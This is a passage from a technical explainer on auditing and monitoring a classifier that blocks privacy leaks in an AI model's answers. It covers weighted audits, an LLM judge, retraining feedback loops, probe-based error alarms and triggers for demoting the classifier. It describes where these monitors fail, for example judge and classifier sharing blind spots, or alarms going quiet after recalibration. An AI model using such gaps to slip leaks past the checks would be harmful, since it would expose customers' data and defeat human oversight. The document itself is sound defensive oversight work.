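The weighting works as it did for the gold set. Each answer read in the high-scoring group represents four, and each one in the low-scoring group represents about 98. These weights are the inverse of the chance that the software picks the answer. If reviewers find 30 leaks in the high-scoring group and one in the low-scoring group, the estimate is

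30 × 4 + 1 × 98 = 218 misses a day

Without the weights, 31 leaks in 15,000 answers would suggest more than 2,000 a day.

This audit is about as precise as a random audit of 24,000 answers, which is a useful but modest saving. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring group, where finding one more or one fewer leak changes the estimate by 98. Wei and colleagues found similar savings on six Reddit forums, where grouping comments by a classifier's score reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%.

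Pinterest does this every day. To estimate how common violations are, Dobi and colleagues give each item a sampling weight of

views × (score^γ + ε)

where the score comes from an existing safety classifier, γ sets how strongly the sample favours high scores, and ε is a small constant that gives every item some chance of selection. For the same number of labels, this finds 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. If the classifier's scores get worse, the estimate stays right on average and its interval widens.

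Sampling can favour high scores too much. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%, but raising it to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. At γ = 4, the sample contained so few low-scoring items that each one had a very large weight.

Some violations also score low. In *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of hate speech on Nigerian Twitter, reviewing the 1% of posts that a classifier ranked highest would find 60% of the hateful ones, and reviewing the top 10% would find 76%. The other 24% of hateful posts were in the lower-ranked 90%.

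### Letting the judge search first

The company can also have the judge read a large random sample of released answers and have people check only the ones it flags. If the judge reads 100,000 answers a day, for about $630, the sample will contain about 20 leaks.

Suppose the judge detects half of the 20 leaks that the classifier misses. It will flag those 10, along with about 1,000 acceptable answers. People can then find 10 leaks by reading about 1,010 answers, instead of about 50,000 chosen at random.

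But the 10 leaks scale up to only 100 misses a day, half the true number. The judge also clears the other 100, so a larger sample would not reveal them. Such shared blind spots are likely because the classifier learned from the judge's labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't fix the estimate using the judge's 90% sensitivity on the gold set, because the judge catches only 50% of the leaks that get past the classifier.

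So people also have to read some answers that neither model flagged. The judge clears about 99,000 of the 100,000 sampled answers, and about one in 9,900 of those is a leak. If reviewers read 1,000 of them at random each day, they will have about a 95% chance of finding at least one leak within a month. That is slow, but even one would reveal a kind of leak that both models miss, and reviewers could then search for more like it. The company can scale up the results from each group separately, then combine them. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the Begg and Greenes method to situations like this, where several tests together determine which cases get checked.

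### Retraining on cases the classifier selected

The company will eventually want to retrain the classifier on recent traffic. It has reviewed labels for the blocked answers. If it treats every released answer without a complaint as acceptable, a month of traffic would add 6,000 leaks wrongly labelled "allow" to the training data, along with 24,000 correctly labelled "block".

The damage can build up from one version to the next. Suppose 100 of the daily leaks are remarks about a neighbour's order, and the classifier blocks 60 and releases 40, with no obvious difference between the two groups. A new classifier trained on those outcomes would learn to score all such remarks at about 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, it would release all 100, and the next training set would label them all "allow".

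*SURF* (2020), which proposes a way to learn from users' corrections, describes how retraining on uncorrected errors can make a classifier worse. Users don't relabel items they agree with, but they may also leave wrong labels uncorrected, so a missing correction is weak evidence that a label is right.

How fast errors build up depends on how many independent labels come in. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) repeatedly retrained an image classifier on a growing dataset, where the classifier labelled either 50% or 80% of each round's new images. The bias grew less than in a worst-case version of the experiment, in which the classifier's calibration didn't improve as the data accumulated. But at least 20% of the new labels came from outside the classifier. A company that never audits released answers gets no outside labels for those answers.

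The remedy is to treat a released answer as unlabelled, rather than acceptable, until a person or the judge has read it. Training should use only the released answers that have been read, weighted by how the software selected them.

Cases that are good for training a classifier may not be good for measuring its performance. *TAR on Social Media* (2021) applies a method from legal document review to moderation and finds that labelling the cases a classifier is least sure about costs less than labelling random ones. It also notes that, in real reviews of this kind, sensitivity is estimated from a labelled random sample. The company should therefore keep part of its random audit out of the training data.

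### Changes that call for fresh validation

An audit measures the classifier on past traffic, under the policy in force at the time. Some changes immediately make its results out of date, and the company usually knows about those changes in advance.

| Change | Why the old evidence may not apply | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New policy | Some correct labels are now wrong | Relabelled gold cases and a retrained classifier |
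| New product or language | Leaks may take unfamiliar forms | Random and planted cases from the new traffic |
| New version of the assistant | Answers may differ in length, wording and leak rate | The new assistant's answers, before launch |
| New or retired judge | Training labels and audits may follow a different standard | Both judges on the same human-labelled cases |

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles policy changes. Experts relabel the existing gold set under the new policy and compare the two sets of labels to see how many cases change and in which direction. The team then tests every labeller, human or automated, against the new labels only. At the privacy gate, the comparison would also show which training examples the company has to relabel.

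New markets need their own labels. *NaijaHate* found that hate-speech classifiers performed poorly on a representative sample of Nigerian posts. A company that launches its assistant in a new language could have the judge label every answer in that language until there are enough cases to test the classifier.

Problems can also arise without any deliberate change. Tian and colleagues run two regular checks to tell the causes apart. They score the language model on the newest cases in the gold set to see whether new kinds of content cause trouble, and they rerun the same model and prompt on an old, fixed version of the set to find technical faults. If the score on the old cases changes, the cause must be in the system itself, such as a software bug or a changed dependency. The company could do the same with the classifier, whose scores on fixed inputs should hardly change.

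### When the judge is retired

The judge's provider may withdraw the model. The classifier will keep working, since it doesn't call the judge, and the labels in the training set will remain. But the company will no longer be able to use the judge to label a new kind of answer, explain an old verdict, or apply a revised policy to old cases.

A new judge will probably apply a somewhat different standard, even with the same prompt. Tian and colleagues compared several models from 2024 and 2025 on adult content. With prompts meant to balance missed violations against false positives, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 16 percentage points more of the violations than GPT-4o, but its false-positive rate was 38 points higher. A classifier trained on labels from two such models would learn an unclear blend of their standards.

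Changing the judge also means that audit results from before and after the change can't be compared directly. If the classifier misses 200 leaks a day, and the old judge detected 100 of them but the new one detects 150, the estimated number of misses will rise by half even though the classifier hasn't changed.

The company can best deal with this while the old judge is still available. It can run both judges on the same answers for a few weeks and have people label the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. It should also save the old judge's scores and reasons, not only its labels. If the old judge is already unavailable, relabelling all 200,000 training examples with the new one costs about $1,300, which seems better than mixing labels from the two. As long as the policy stays the same, the company can test the new judge and the old classifier against the same human gold labels.

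### Estimating errors between audits

Audits are slow, so a continuous estimate of how often the classifier is wrong would help. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) proposes a method that provides one and also corrects some of the errors. The method uses probes on a safety classifier's internal activations to estimate the chance that the classifier's verdict conflicts with the company's policy.

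The method leaves the classifier unchanged and trains one probe for its "safe" verdicts and another for its "unsafe" ones. A "safe" verdict is wrong when the classifier missed a violation, and an "unsafe" verdict is wrong when it flagged something harmless, so the signs of error may differ. If the probe gives a verdict less than a 50% chance of being right, the software reverses it. In all 60 paired comparisons, two separate probes worked better than one shared probe.

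The idea works only if the classifier learned more about language in its original training than it uses for its verdicts. The study's classifiers are language models with billions of parameters, but a small text encoder like the privacy classifier may have less unused information for a probe to find.

Sandoval and Topcu used GPT-5-Nano with a written policy as their standard of truth, both to train the probes and for the main scores. They then scored the same corrections against human labels:

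| Classifier and dataset | Agreement with GPT-5-Nano | Missed violations recovered | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 89.2% → 92.2% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 91.7% → 92.3% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 81.3% → 91.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 95.0% → 94.6% |
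| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 98.7% → 95.7% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 90.3% → 93.8% |

The correction raised the classifier's agreement with GPT-5-Nano in all six cases but lowered its agreement with human labels in two. In those two, the classifier had already matched the human labels more often than GPT-5-Nano did, and the correction moved its decisions closer to GPT-5-Nano's. (WildGuard had been trained on some of the WildGuardMix cases, which probably inflates its starting figure.) The method can use human labels instead of the judge's, and a company whose classifier is already better than its judge would need to use them.

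The same probes can raise an alarm without new labels. The software counts verdicts that the probes flag as doubtful and compares the count with the count for normal traffic. Sandoval and Topcu tested this by gradually adding content from one of ten harm categories that the probes had never seen. The alarm went off in all 100 of these runs, at which point the new content made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. It also went off in 14 of 90 runs with no added content. A standard monitor of the classifier's scores also detected all 100 changes, slightly later but with no false alarms.

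Leaks of all kinds make up only 0.1% of traffic at the privacy gate. Even if the number of leaks tripled, traffic would change far less than it did in this test, so the alarm is better suited to large shifts, such as a new product, than to a new kind of rare leak.

After an alarm, the system collects 300 new labels, retrains the probes and tests them on another 300 cases. It accepts the update if sensitivity and the false positive rate are within five percentage points of their earlier levels. If not, it can collect more labels up to three times before it flags the classifier for retraining. Its updates met the acceptance rule after 79 of 100 simulated changes. Sensitivity improved in only 44 of those 79 cases, and the median change across all 79 was a gain of 1.4 points, so in many cases there was little to repair.

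After each repair, the system treated the new mix of traffic as normal. In two of five longer simulations, a later change then raised no alarm, so nobody collected the labels that could have shown whether the change did harm. The privacy gate should therefore keep its scheduled random audits, whatever its monitors report.

### When to withdraw the classifier

When the company approves the classifier, it should also set the triggers for demoting it, because they will be harder to agree on during an incident. Some triggers need no statistics. If a new assistant goes live before anyone has tested the classifier on that assistant's answers, or a scheduled audit doesn't happen, the evidence for letting the classifier decide alone is out of date. A technical fault, such as a change in the classifier's scores on the fixed test cases, should also be enough to demote it.

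If audits can trigger the classifier's demotion, the threshold must allow for chance. Suppose the company approved the classifier knowing that it misses about 200 leaks a day, and people read 15,000 random released answers each week. They should find about three leaks. If finding seven or more triggers demotion, the classifier will be demoted in about one week in 30 even though its miss rate hasn't risen. The same threshold has a 79% chance each week of catching a rise to 600 misses a day, but only a 39% chance of catching a rise to 400.

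The judge's daily screening reacts faster. It should find about 70 confirmed leaks a week, or about 140 if misses double, and that increase would be hard to mistake for chance. It finds only leaks that the judge can detect, so the company needs both triggers. Like promotion, demotion can apply to one kind of data or one language at a time.

The classifier's replacement depends on which errors have increased. If the classifier blocks too many good answers, the judge can recheck every blocked answer. This costs about $10 a day for 1,600 answers, and the other answers go through as quickly as before.

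Rechecking blocked answers can't catch leaks the classifier missed. Lowering the threshold helps if those leaks score just below it, but a new kind of leak may score close to zero. The safe response is to go back to having the judge read every answer, which costs $6,300 a day. There are too many answers for people to review instead, so the company has to keep a judge ready, with a tested prompt and the provider's permission to run at least 20 requests at once, and more at busy times.

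Going back to the previous classifier is quicker and cheaper, but it makes sense only if the latest version introduced the fault. If the traffic or the policy has changed, the older version will probably do no better. If the judge is no longer available and nobody has validated a replacement, the company may have to limit the assistant, for example by stopping address lookups or by blocking any address that doesn't match the customer's account.

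The company also has to find out what has already leaked. If it keeps released answers for a while, the judge can review them, starting with the affected feature and working back to the last satisfactory audit. People can then check the answers the judge flags and warn the customers whose data leaked.

Software can demote the classifier automatically, but a person should decide when to restore it, much as a person has to take over when Meta's controller halts. The repaired classifier should first pass a test with enough cases, none of which were used in the repair. In the one case where Sandoval and Topcu retrained a classifier, the probe without retraining had failed a 300-case test with only 47 violations but passed on a larger set with 573, so the expensive retraining may not have been necessary.
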